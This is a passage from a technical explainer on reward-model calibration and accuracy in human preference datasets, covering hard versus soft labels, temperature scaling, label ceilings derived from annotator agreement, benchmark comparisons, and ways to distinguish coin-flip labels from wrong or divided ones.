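| HelpSteer3, 1 billion | 69.1% / 64.8% | 0.22 / 0.25 | 0.81 / 0.89 | 59.0% / 59.0% | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.88 / 1.00 |
| PersonalLLM, 1 billion | 71.3% / 68.6% | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.72 / 1.28 | 57.5% / 58.5% | 0.26 / 0.31 | 0.76 / 1.23 |
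| HelpSteer2, 1 billion | 72.2% / 73.5% | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.58 | 57.3% / 57.4% | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| HelpSteer2, 8 billion | 87.1% / 85.1% | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 60.4% / 60.0% | 0.25 / 0.24 | 0.73 / 0.67 |

Hard labels hurt calibration on both tests for MultiPref, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. The 8-billion-parameter MultiPref models show this most clearly, because their accuracy on PPE-P differs by only half a point. The soft-label model has a cross-entropy of 0.66, and the hard-label model has 0.91. For comparison, a model that is right on 60% of pairs would have a cross-entropy of 0.67 if it always gave the response it scores higher a 60% chance, and 0.91 if it always gave that response a chance of about 87%.

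For the smaller MultiPref models, switching from soft to hard labels improved accuracy but worsened calibration. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 45% to 59%, and cross-entropy rose from 0.73 to 1.13. The soft-label model was wrong more often than right, but its margins were small enough that its errors added little to the cross-entropy.

HelpSteer2 is the exception. The choice between hard and soft labels made almost no difference to the smaller model, and the larger one had a better cross-entropy on PPE-P with hard labels (0.67) than with soft ones (0.73). One likely reason is that HelpSteer2's annotators disagreed less often than MultiPref's, so its hard and soft labels were more alike. The choice of checkpoint may also matter. Fang and colleagues saved the models every 50 steps and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data, which for a hard-label run could be one from before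 the margins grew large.

The experiment probably understates what hard labels do to coin-flip pairs, because Fang and colleagues discarded every pair whose votes split evenly, leaving no training pairs with a target of 50%. The experiment also can't distinguish coin flips from divided pairs, since a Bradley-Terry model shrinks the margin for both.

### Why the test set matters

A reward model's confidence can be excessive on one test and justified on another. A model with a margin of 1.4 on every pair gives the higher-scored response an 80% chance of being preferred. If it is right on 87% of a test's pairs, it is slightly underconfident and its cross-entropy is 0.40. If it is right on only 60%, it is overconfident and its cross-entropy is 0.78, which is worse than assigning 50% to every pair.

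The 3-billion-parameter models trained on MultiPref come close to this situation. Hard majority-vote labels improved the Brier score on RewardBench from 0.209 to 0.194, because accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75.9%, but worsened it on PPE-P from 0.236 to 0.295. A developer who checked only RewardBench would conclude that hard labels had improved the model's calibration.

Most published calibration figures come from tests like RewardBench. In *RewardUQ*, models trained on UltraFeedback had expected calibration errors below 0.1 on RewardBench, about half the error Shen and colleagues found for a 7-billion-parameter chat model with the same training data and test. *RewardUQ* chose its training settings partly for low calibration error, which may explain the difference. Its smallest models gave probabilities close to 50% on most pairs. Increasing model size improved the paper's main ranking score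 by less and less, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports calibration errors between 5% and 27% on RewardBench, but these are for predictions of whether a single answer is bad, normal or good, so they aren't comparable with errors in pairwise preferences. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, found that reward models with higher benchmark accuracy tended to be better calibrated. Neither result shows how well the predicted probabilities match a split vote.

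### Measurements against human votes

*CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. The site's ratings imply a win rate for any two chatbots. A reward model also implies a win rate, which is the average probability it gives, over a set of prompts, that the first chatbot's answer beats the second's.

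Zhu, Tan and colleagues calculated the mismatch by taking the gap between the stronger chatbot's expected win rate and the win rate the reward model gave it, then dividing by the expected win rate. If people preferred each chatbot half of the time and the reward model gave one of them 75% on average, the mismatch would be 0.5. Five popular reward models had mismatches of 0.64, 0.55, 0.53, 0.51 and 0.16. These figures don't represent typical errors, because they come from a single pair of chatbots that the researchers picked for its large mismatch.

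This comparison can't detect overconfidence on coin flips either. A reward model that gave 95% to a randomly chosen side of every evenly matched pair would still average about 50% for each chatbot. The mismatches show a consistent bias towards one chatbot's answers, which Zhu, Tan and colleagues correct by adding a constant to that chatbot's scores.

Checking a model's probabilities on individual pairs requires many votes per pair. Few datasets have them, so the experiments in *Judging with Confidence* (2025) used votes from a language model that played randomly chosen personas. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected human votes, with 25 annotators for each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests. With 25 votes, the estimate for an evenly split pair still has a typical error of 10 percentage points, but averaging over many pairs would reduce it.

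Jiang and colleagues used the votes to measure correlation instead of calibration. The scores of six leading reward models correlated less with human judgement on answers of similar quality and on those that divided annotators. Part of this drop is automatic, because restricting a sample to answers with similar ratings lowers the correlation even if a model's errors stay the same size. Correlation also ignores the size of the margins, so doubling them all would not change the result.

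### What a temperature can correct

A developer can also adjust the probabilities after training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer wherever an application needs reliable probabilities. The most common method for neural networks is temperature scaling, which divides every margin m by the same positive number T, so the model's probability becomes σ(m/T). The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out labels. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident, but no temperature changes which answer scores higher.

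Temperature scaling works well when all the margins are too large by the same factor. In the earlier example, where training tripled every margin, a temperature of 3 restores perfect calibration.

Temperature scaling can't fix the calibration of a model that gives the same margin to clear pairs and coin-flip pairs. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a margin of 2 on every pair. On half of the pairs, 95% of annotators agree with the model, and on the other half they split evenly. The model's preferred answer then wins 72.5% of the time overall, so the best temperature is 2.06, which lowers every predicted probability from 88% to 72.5%. That is still too low for the clear pairs and too high for the coin-flip pairs.

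| | Probability on clear pairs | Probability on even pairs | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 88% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Temperature of 2.06 | 72.5% | 72.5% | 0.59 |
| True odds | 95% | 50% | 0.45 |

The corrected model has an expected calibration error of zero, even though its prediction is wrong by 22.5 percentage points on every pair. The measure puts all the pairs in the same bin, where the overestimates and underestimates cancel. A reader can detect the problem from the cross-entropy, but only by knowing that a value of 0.45 was possible.

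More flexible corrections have the same limit if they use only the margin. Isotonic regression, for example, can fit any rising curve from margins to probabilities, but it still gives two pairs with equal margins the same probability. Such corrections can help with coin flips only to the extent that their margins are already smaller than those of other pairs.

The MultiPref results suggest that the limit matters in practice. Training on all labels instead of majority votes shrank the average margins about as much as a temperature of 2 would have. This fixed the overconfidence on average, but the models still gave nearly the same probability to pairs that annotators agreed on and pairs that divided them. A temperature would have kept margins smaller on ties than on other pairs, so it could preserve whatever the model had learned about even pairs. The random flips that lowered calibration error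 in Shen and colleagues' experiment also work by shrinking margins.

### Which labels to fit the temperature on

A temperature fitted on majority votes will usually be too low for individual annotators, whose choices are less predictable than a majority's. If 60% of annotators prefer an answer, it wins a vote among three of them 65% of the time and a vote among five 68% of the time. If 75% prefer it, it wins those votes 84% and 90% of the time. Majority labels therefore exaggerate weak preferences, but a true coin flip stays at 50% however many people vote.

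Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured the effect outside reward modelling. Dogah used images with about 51 human labels each and sentence pairs with 100 labels each, for which people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. For each of nine combinations of model and dataset, Dogah fitted one temperature to single hard labels and another to the shares of human votes. The vote-share temperature was always higher, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48. Using the hard-label temperature instead worsened the Brier score against the vote shares by 0.002 to 0.003 on images and by 0.045 to 0.134 on sentence pairs. Isotonic regression showed the same pattern.

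Some of the difference on sentences probably has another cause. Dogah fitted the first temperature on a separate validation set and the second on half of the test set, which consists of unusually ambiguous sentences. In five of the six sentence experiments, the second temperature, fitted on vote shares, also gave better calibration against the majority labels. That wouldn't happen if the type of label were the only difference, so the validation set probably had easier examples. A developer who calibrates a reward model on clear pairs and uses it on close ones would make the same mistake.

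*Labels have Human Values* (2026) describes a Bradley-Terry model that avoids the limits of a single temperature by learning one for each group of human values. It averages these temperatures when a label reflects several groups. The same difference in scores can then mean near-certainty for one group and an almost even chance for another. To use this method for coin flips, the developer would first have to know which pairs belong in the high-temperature group, and a single hard label per pair doesn't provide that information.

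## Why is held-out accuracy on public preference data often only 60 to 70 percent?

A reward model's held-out accuracy is the share of pairs outside its training data on which it scores the labelled winner higher. Guessing gives 50%, and trained models often reach only 60 to 70% on public preference data. Coin-flip labels can account for some of the shortfall from 100%, because no model can predict them better than chance. Models also get some predictable labels wrong, and the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error.

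### Published accuracies

Early reward models also had low accuracy. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI trained reward models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) quotes accuracies of 57.4% and 62.3% for two of those models and reports 64.8% for its own replication. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 72.4% for the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

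In *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (PPE), Frick, Li and colleagues tested 13 reward models on a benchmark of 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes by 6,120 people. Fang and colleagues later used these votes as their PPE-P test. The table also includes the HH-RLHF result of Wang, Zheng and colleagues, which is approximate because it was read from a plot, and the two datasets that Verhoeven and colleagues studied.

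| Test labels | Reward model | Year | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summary comparisons | 1.3 billion parameters | 2020 | 57.4% |
| OpenAI summary comparisons | 6.7 billion parameters | 2020 | 62.3% |
| OpenAI summary comparisons, different selection | 1.3 billion parameters | 2022 | 64.8% |
| OpenAI's InstructGPT comparisons | 6 billion parameters | 2022 | 72.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2024 | about 70% |
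| PPE votes, hard prompts only | 13 models from several developers | 2024 | 56.6–66.6% |
| PPE votes | 1 and 8 billion parameters | 2026 | 56–60% |
| PRISM | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 2026 | 65% |
| Community Alignment | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 2026 | 72% |

We can't use these figures to rank the datasets by label quality. The 13 models tested on PPE were trained on other data, and some of them learned from ratings instead of Bradley-Terry comparisons. The PRISM and Community Alignment models were each trained and tested on the same dataset, but on different users.

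The choice of test pairs can matter as much as the model. In 2023, Meta's helpfulness reward model for Llama 2 was about 81% accurate on pairs with the clearest preferences and about 55% accurate on pairs where annotators were least certain. Its accuracy would have been 67.7% on a test set with equal numbers of each, and a developer could have moved it anywhere between 55% and 81% by changing the mix.

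Several datasets leave out some close pairs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic kept a comparison in HH-RLHF only if the annotator's stated preference was stronger than the weakest option on the scale. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues dropped the near-ties and another 10% of pairs, on which even the three most similar judgements were far apart. Agreement corrected for chance rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Such filtering tends to raise a model's accuracy even if the model doesn't improve.

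### The label ceiling

Suppose an annotator chooses answer A over answer B with probability p. A model that scores A higher matches the label with probability p, and one that scores B higher matches it with probability 1 − p. The best any model can do on this pair is therefore max(p, 1 − p). Averaging over all test pairs gives the label ceiling, the highest held-out accuracy any model could reach given the randomness in the labels:

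label ceiling = E[max(p, 1 − p)].

Weak preferences also lower the maximum accuracy a reward model can reach, even when no label is a coin flip. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and every pair has a true margin of 1, a perfect reward model will match only 73% of the labels.

To see what coin flips do on their own, let q be their share of the test pairs and let a be the model's accuracy on the rest. The measured accuracy is then

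q/2 + (1 − q)a.

Say 40% of the pairs are coin flips (q = 0.4) and the model is right on 85% of the pairs with predictable labels (a = 0.85). The coin flips then contribute 20 percentage points of accuracy and the other pairs contribute 51, for a total of 71%. A developer who saw only the total might think the model is poor.

The maximum achievable accuracy is higher when the test labels are majority votes, because these are more predictable than single labels. On pairs that divide annotators, a model given the annotator's identity could also exceed the maximum for models given only the text.

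### What annotator agreement implies about the ceiling

Few datasets have enough labels per pair to estimate p, but many papers report how often two annotators agree. If two people judge a pair independently, both choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1 − p)². If d is the distance between p and one half, they agree with probability 1/2 + 2d², and the best possible accuracy on the pair is 1/2 + d.

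Let A now stand for the average agreement over all pairs. It fixes the average of d² at (2A − 1)/4, but the ceiling depends on the average of d. Two facts limit how far apart these can be:

- Since d is at most 1/2, 2d² is never larger than d. The ceiling is therefore at least A.
- The average of d can't exceed the square root of the average of d². The ceiling is therefore at most (1 + √(2A − 1))/2.

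If two annotators agree on 63% of pairs, the ceiling on held-out accuracy is between 63% and 75.5%. If they agree on 72.6%, it is between 72.6% and 83.6%. The ceiling is lowest if every pair is either a coin flip or unanimous, in which case 63% agreement means 74% of pairs are coin flips. It is highest if every pair has the same strength of preference. At 63% agreement, 75.5% of annotators would then favour one answer on each pair, and no pair would be a coin flip. An agreement rate of A therefore limits the share of coin flips to 2(1 − A) but sets no minimum.

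Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked to judge. The annotators for *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed on 61.65% of pairs when they gave one overall preference, 69.00% when they judged only helpfulness, and 66.53% when they judged only safety. If one answer is more helpful and the other is safer, annotators have to weigh the two to give an overall preference, and they may weigh them differently. Annotators for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons.

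| Who judged what | Agreement | Range for the ceiling | Largest possible share of coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF*, overall preference | 61.7% | 61.7–74.1% | 77% |
| Bai and colleagues, researchers against crowdworkers | 63% | 63–75.5% (rough) | 74% |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety | 66.5% | 66.5–78.7% | 67% |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness | 69.0% | 69.0–80.8% | 62% |
| *RMB*, helpfulness | 70% | 70–81.6% | 60% |
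| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, annotators | 72% | 72–83.2% | 56% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, annotators who supplied training data | 72.6% | 72.6–83.6% | 55% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, other annotators | 77.3% | 77.3–86.9% | 45% |
| *RMB*, harmlessness | 86% | 86–92.4% | 28% |

Later papers often cite the Anthropic and OpenAI figures as evidence of noisy labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues, for example, cite Bai and colleagues for an agreement rate of about 60 to 70% among crowdworkers. But Bai and colleagues report 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, and the formula applies only to two people drawn from the same group.

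The upper limit of 75.5% can fail when crowdworkers and researchers have different standards. Suppose crowdworkers always chose the longer answer, researchers always chose the more accurate one, and the longer answer was also the more accurate one in 63% of pairs. The two groups would agree on 63% of pairs, but a model could predict every crowdworker's label from length alone, so the ceiling on accuracy would be 100%. The lower limit still holds, because a researcher's choice is itself a prediction of the crowdworker's label, and no prediction can beat the ceiling on average.

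The 63% is also a rough estimate, with a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, because it comes from about 320 pairs. Bai and colleagues suspect that these pairs were unrepresentative, since their reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

The 72.6% figure from Ouyang and colleagues fits the formula better because it compares annotators with one another. Their reward model predicted the same group's preferences with almost identical accuracy, 72.4%. Agreement between annotators is only a lower limit on the best achievable accuracy, so the model may still have had room to improve. If 80% of annotators prefer the same answer on every pair, two annotators agree just 68% of the time because both choices contain randomness, while a model that always picks the popular answer is right 80% of the time.

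In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, single annotators matched the researchers' choices 72% of the time on pairs with several labels. Using the most common label among three annotators raised agreement to 77%, so 72% was not the upper limit.

In the same study, researchers agreed with each other on about 80% of the easiest comparisons, between a machine-written summary and a human one, but on only about 65% of the hardest, between two summaries from the same trained model. The corresponding ceilings on held-out accuracy are 80 to 89% and 65 to 77%. Preference datasets that pair answers from the same model, or from closely related ones, probably resemble the harder case. Shen and colleagues found that HH-RLHF, whose answers come from one family of models, contains many more pairs with similar wording than UltraFeedback does.

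### The same models on cleaner labels

One way to look for noise in test labels is to keep the reward model fixed and change the labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues did this with HH-RLHF. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs, and measured the model's accuracy against the original labels, against GPT-4's labels, and on only the pairs where the two agreed.

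Accuracy peaked at roughly 70% on the original labels, 70% on GPT-4's labels and just over 80% on the pairs where the two sets of labels agreed. The peak came after about 4,500 steps, near the end of the first epoch, and accuracy then fell on all three sets. Since the same model was tested on all three, its training can't explain the gap of about 10 points.

Accuracies of 70%, 70% and 80% imply that GPT-4's choices matched about two-thirds of the original labels, and that the reward model's choices matched about half of the remaining third. Either coin-flip labels or a mixture of wrong labels and GPT-4 mistakes would produce this result.

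Some labels look wrong. In one training pair, the user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the labelled winner is "That's a tough one." The losing response gives a paragraph of sensible advice. Ten reward models scored the labelled winner an average of 5.9 points below the loser, even though they had trained on that label. A held-out pair like this lowers measured accuracy more than a coin-flip label does, because a model that scores the better response higher is always marked wrong instead of half the time.

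However, keeping only the pairs on which GPT-4 and the label agree also removes hard pairs with correct labels, because GPT-4 makes mistakes too. In a hypothetical test set, every label is correct and half of the pairs are easy. The reward model is right on 90% of the easy pairs and GPT-4 on 95%, and both guess on the hard ones. The reward model's accuracy is 70% on the full set. The filter keeps 95% of the easy pairs but only half of the hard ones, which raises the reward model's accuracy to 76%.

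| | Original labels | GPT-4's labels | Pairs where both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate result on HH-RLHF | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Half easy pairs, half hard pairs with correct labels | 70% | 68% | 76% |
| Half easy pairs, half coin flips | 70% | 68% | 76% |

If the labels in the difficult half are coin flips instead, every number stays the same. The reward model and GPT-4 each match a random label half the time, which is also how often they match a correct label by guessing. The experiment therefore can't distinguish random labels from questions that are too hard for both models.

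GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the labels in the 500-pair group with the highest preference strength, but only 16.4% in the group with the lowest. The filter therefore removes most of the pairs on which reward models contradict the label most strongly, which almost automatically raises measured accuracy. GPT-4's agreement with the reward models on those pairs is some evidence that the labels are wrong, but GPT-4 and the reward models could also share a bias, such as one toward longer answers.

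GPT-4 seems to be a reasonable substitute for careful annotators. In the study's checks, its choices matched those of human annotators 91% of the time, and the humans matched one another 93% of the time.

The experiment also shows that higher accuracy on the original labels isn't always better. The standard model reached a higher peak accuracy on them than models trained with corrections for noise, but this advantage disappeared on the two sets that used GPT-4's judgement. Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the standard model had fitted noise. That noise must have included consistent errors or habits that appeared in both the training and validation labels, because fitting purely random labels doesn't help a model predict new ones.

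### Why RewardBench scores are so much higher

Many reward models score above 90% on RewardBench, and the best model in HelpSteer2-Preference reached 94.1%. This doesn't contradict accuracies of 60 to 70% elsewhere, because RewardBench has very different pairs and labels. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the benchmark has 2,985 tasks in four categories:

- **Chat** compares an answer from a good model with one from a bad model.
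- **Chat-Hard** compares a great answer with a good one.
- **Safety** compares a refusal with an answer that complies with an unsafe request.
- **Reasoning** compares correct and incorrect answers to mathematics and programming problems.

In some test sets, most pairs have a clear winner by design, so the highest accuracy the labels allow should be close to 100%. In pairs of everyday chatbot answers, both answers may be correct and differ mainly in length or tone. Two reward models were tested on both kinds of pairs, and their scores differed by more than 30 points between the two kinds.

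| | RewardBench | PPE votes, hard prompts | PPE correctness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8% | 56.6% | 56% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0% | 59.3% | 61% |
| Athene-RM-70B | n/a | 66.6% | 69% |
| Scoring by length alone | n/a | 59.8% | 46% |

Random votes can't explain the whole difference. A group of language-model judges matched 68.6% of the same votes, so the highest achievable accuracy must be at least about that. The Skywork model scored 12 points lower than the judges.

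PPE's correctness test uses questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each question and used an automatic check to label them correct or incorrect, so the labels don't depend on taste. Nine reward models still chose the correct response over an incorrect one only 56 to 69% of the time. Accuracy between 60 and 70% can therefore occur even when the labels have hardly any randomness.

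RewardBench may also overstate reward models' accuracy. Verhoeven and colleagues note that scores dropped markedly on its successor, RewardBench 2, which excludes prompts similar to those in common training data.

### Weak models, new conditions and shortcuts

More training data or a larger network often raises accuracy, which would be impossible if the model were already at the label ceiling. In those cases, some of the shortfall comes from the model or its training data. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of both dataset size and model size. In the 2020 summary experiments, increasing the model from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.3%, although each figure has an uncertainty of about 2 points. Shen and colleagues measured average gains of 2.4 to 4.7% for each doubling of the training data on SafeRLHF.

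A plateau in held-out accuracy can also have causes other than coin-flip labels. For instance, a model may lack the knowledge to check a difficult answer, and more preference labels of the same kind won't supply it.

Noisy training labels can also lower accuracy on a test with clean labels. Wang and colleagues compare published results on Chat-Hard, the RewardBench category with the closest pairs. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters scored no more than 60% after training on HH-RLHF, Open Assistant or the original HelpSteer, but over 80% after training on HelpSteer2. The test was the same each time, so noise in its labels can't explain the difference. Noise in the training labels is one possible explanation, but the datasets also differ in prompts and answers.

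Distribution shift, a change between the training and test conditions, can also lower accuracy, for example when the test data comes from new annotators. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups and trained on four at a time. Accuracy was 72.4% for annotators in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the group left out. Verhoeven and colleagues found a larger effect in the Community Alignment dataset. Their models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

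Accuracy can also fall when the test labels judge a different quality from the training labels. Bai and colleagues trained some models mainly on helpfulness and others mainly on harmlessness, and each did much worse than chance on the other quality. Coin flips in the test labels could only have pulled accuracy towards 50%. The models fell well below that because they consistently preferred the wrong answers, since refusing a dangerous request is harmless but unhelpful.

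Reward models also learn shortcuts, which are features that usually go with better answers but don't make them better. Length alone predicts 59.8% of the PPE votes on hard prompts, a higher accuracy than that of five of the 13 reward models, but it does worse than guessing on the correctness test. In PRISM, Verhoeven and colleagues found that models had learned to detect the style of particular chatbots. Accuracy dropped sharply on held-out comparisons that a usually popular chatbot lost.

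Bai and colleagues give an example in which their reward models strongly preferred the clearly worse of two responses. A user asks how American presidential elections work. In the better response, the assistant admits that it doesn't know, while the worse one is a fluent explanation that wrongly puts the number of electors at 270. There are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win. Anthropic's researchers wrote both responses, so the pair was also unlike the machine-written answers in the training data.

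### Why one accuracy can't reveal the share of coin flips

A held-out accuracy of 65% is compatible with almost any share of coin-flip labels in the test set up to 70%. The more accurate the model is on the remaining pairs, the larger that share can be.

| Share of coin flips in the test set | Accuracy on the other pairs | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 65% |
| 30% | 71% | 65% |
| 50% | 80% | 65% |
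| 70% | 100% | 65% |

In the first row, a better model could in principle reach 100% accuracy if every label were predictable. In the last row, the model already gets every predictable label right. A developer who mistakes the first case for the last may stop improving a weak model, and the opposite mistake may lead them to spend money on a larger model that is no more accurate.

Good calibration doesn't prove that a model's errors come from noisy labels. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, so when the margin between two responses was small, the one the model scored higher won only slightly more than half the time. But a weak model can also be well calibrated, even on pairs where an expert would nearly always be right.

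Bai and colleagues report a similarly ambiguous result. When they tested pairs in which both answers scored above a minimum, accuracy fell as they raised that minimum. They list three possible reasons: good answers may be harder to tell apart, the training data contain fewer of them, and two high-scoring answers are likely to have similar scores. Only the third is directly about close pairs, and one answer in a close pair can still be better than the other.

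A reward model with low accuracy on single pairs can still rank chatbots well. The Skywork model matched only 56.6% of the PPE votes on hard prompts, but when Frick and colleagues used its scores to rank the 20 chatbots in the data, the ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the human one. Scoring by length matched more of the votes (59.8%), but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.34. Averaging over many votes largely cancels random errors but not a consistent bias towards long answers. Accuracy still matters for training, because in a separate experiment by Frick and colleagues, accuracy on human votes predicted how well a reward model would train a chatbot, while the ranking correlation had almost no predictive value.

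Collecting at least four labels per test pair would narrow the range for the ceiling. If a fraction 1/2 + d of annotators prefer one response, three annotators are unanimous with probability 1/4 + 3d². This depends on the same d² as agreement between two, so a third label adds no new information. Four are unanimous with probability 1/8 + 3d² + 2d⁴, and the d⁴ term does add information. At 72.6% agreement between two annotators, four would be unanimous on 52% of pairs if every pair were either a coin flip or unanimous, and on 49% if every pair had the same strength of preference. Distinguishing even these two extremes takes over a thousand pairs.

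With many more labels per pair, a developer could estimate p, the probability that a labeler prefers a given response. But using the larger side's share of the votes would overstate the highest accuracy a model could expect to reach. When 25 people vote on a true coin flip, the larger side gets about 58% of the votes on average, even though no model can expect to exceed 50% accuracy on that pair.

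## How can coin-flip pairs be told apart from wrong labels and divided annotators?

A developer needs evidence about a pair beyond a single label to tell whether it is a coin flip, a wrong label or a case where annotators are divided. If the label favours answer A, the annotator may have had no preference, may have meant to choose B, or may firmly prefer A while many other people firmly prefer B. The dataset records the same label in all three cases.

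| | Other people label the pair | The same person labels it again | Annotators may call a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip label | About an even split | Changes about half the time | Many do |
| Wrong label | Nearly all contradict the label | Usually corrects it | Few do |
| Divided pair | A split, even or uneven | Rarely changes | Few do |

### Labels from other people

Extra annotators are most useful for finding wrong labels. Suppose the recorded label favours A but 95% of annotators would choose B. Five new annotators would all choose B 77% of the time, compared with 3% for a coin-flip pair. A unanimous vote against the label therefore multiplies the odds that it is wrong, rather than a coin flip, by about 25. If the dataset has ten coin-flip labels for every wrong one, those odds start at 1 to 10 and rise to only about 2.5 to 1.

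*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) includes two pairs from OpenAI's summary comparisons with 22 votes each. In the first, the writer is dating a married man, and all 22 people chose the summary that mentions his separation from his wife. A label favoring the other summary would almost certainly be wrong. In the second, both summaries ask whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip, and the vote was 11 to 11.

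Neither label would be wrong on the road-trip pair, but two equal camps with opposite preferences would split the vote just as people with no preference would. The true share could still be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. More votes would narrow that range but wouldn't show whether the annotators were divided or had no preference.

Graded votes help a little, because two camps should produce strong preferences on both sides. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an "opposition index" for items with around five annotators, too few for the usual statistical tests for two peaks. It uses the shares of low, middle and high ratings:

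index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid).

If two of five annotators call A much better, two call B much better and one sees no difference, the index is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.64. If those four had said only "slightly better", a developer would want a value near zero, which requires counting slight preferences as middle ratings. But on five-point scales, Zhang and Çöltekin group the two lowest ratings together and the two highest together, which would give 0.64 again. They tested the index on ratings of offensive language, hate speech and toxicity, so its usefulness for preference pairs is unknown.

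### The same person, asked twice

When annotators see the same pair repeatedly, those with a firm preference should repeat their choice, and those without one should not do so consistently. Saravanan and colleagues measure this by scoring a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, then averaging each person's scores over many independent attempts at the same pair. This average, m, is 1 for someone who always chooses A and 0 for someone who chooses at random. Across all annotators, m has mean μ and variance τ, where τ measures the persistent disagreement between people.

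Multiplying two choices together gives +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. They therefore differ with probability (1 − average product)/2.

- For two different annotators, the average product is μ², so they disagree with probability D_diff = (1 − μ²)/2.
- For one annotator asked twice, it is the average of m², which equals μ² + τ. The two choices disagree with probability D_same = (1 − μ² − τ)/2.

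Subtracting one from the other leaves

D_diff − D_same = τ/2.

Suppose two annotators disagree about a pair 50% of the time, but an annotator who labels it again contradicts their earlier choice only 20% of the time. The gap is 0.30, so τ is 0.6. These rates would arise if annotators were evenly split over which response they preferred and each chose their preferred response 89% of the time. If annotators also contradicted themselves 50% of the time, τ would be zero and the pair would be a coin flip.

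A τ of zero doesn't show whether people waver between the answers or see a tie. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeated forced choices can't separate these cases, but that offering a tie or "no answer" option does. That option gives no information about τ, so a developer who wants to measure τ and also separate the two cases needs both repeated forced choices and the extra option.

Measuring τ on one evenly split pair with a typical error of 0.1 takes about 100 people, each choosing twice. A few hundred labels spread over many pairs would estimate the average τ of a dataset about as well, so the method is more practical for auditing a dataset than for sorting it pair by pair. Saravanan and colleagues confirmed the algebra but not the assumptions about people, because they tested the method only on synthetic data generated from their own model, with 512 ordinary labels per pair plus up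 to 64 repeats and 64 labels with the tie option.

The main assumption is that a person's two attempts are independent. If annotators remember their earlier choice and stick to it, a coin-flip pair looks like one that divides annotators. If half of the annotators do this on a true coin flip, they never contradict themselves, while the rest contradict themselves half the time. D_same then falls to 25%, and the formula gives a τ of 0.5 instead of zero.

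Position habits can have the same effect. If half of the annotators always choose the answer on the left and half always choose the one on the right, they seem to have firm, opposing preferences as long as the order stays the same. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a better design, in which annotators saw some pairs again after a long delay with the two answers swapped. They also saw pairs of identical answers as an attention check. No repeated rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale, although different annotators often disagreed. However, they were rating how similar two answers were, and people may be less consistent about which answer they prefer.

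Few preference datasets allow the full comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who judged a pair again preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. This gives a D_same of 32%, although some of the changes may have been to a tie, because the scale included "about the same". There is no matching D_diff, because each participant judged answers written for them from their own memories. A D_diff from another dataset can't fill the gap, because both rates have to come from the same pairs and the same kind of annotator. For example, the annotators for InstructGPT disagreed with one another on 27.4% of pairs, and subtracting 32% from that would make τ negative, which is impossible for a variance.

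Ghafouri and colleagues found accidental repeats in PRISM. In 44 cases, one person had rated the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One user typed "Hello", received an ordinary greeting, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases to non-attitudes and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. Another four looked like misreadings, such as a rating of 47 and then 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt, so repeats can also expose wrong labels. But the 44 cases were selected because they were inconsistent, so they don't show how common inconsistency is, and the causes are the researchers' interpretation.

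Annotators who are each perfectly consistent may still disagree because they interpret the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Repeated labels would then give a large τ, even though clearer instructions might remove the disagreement.

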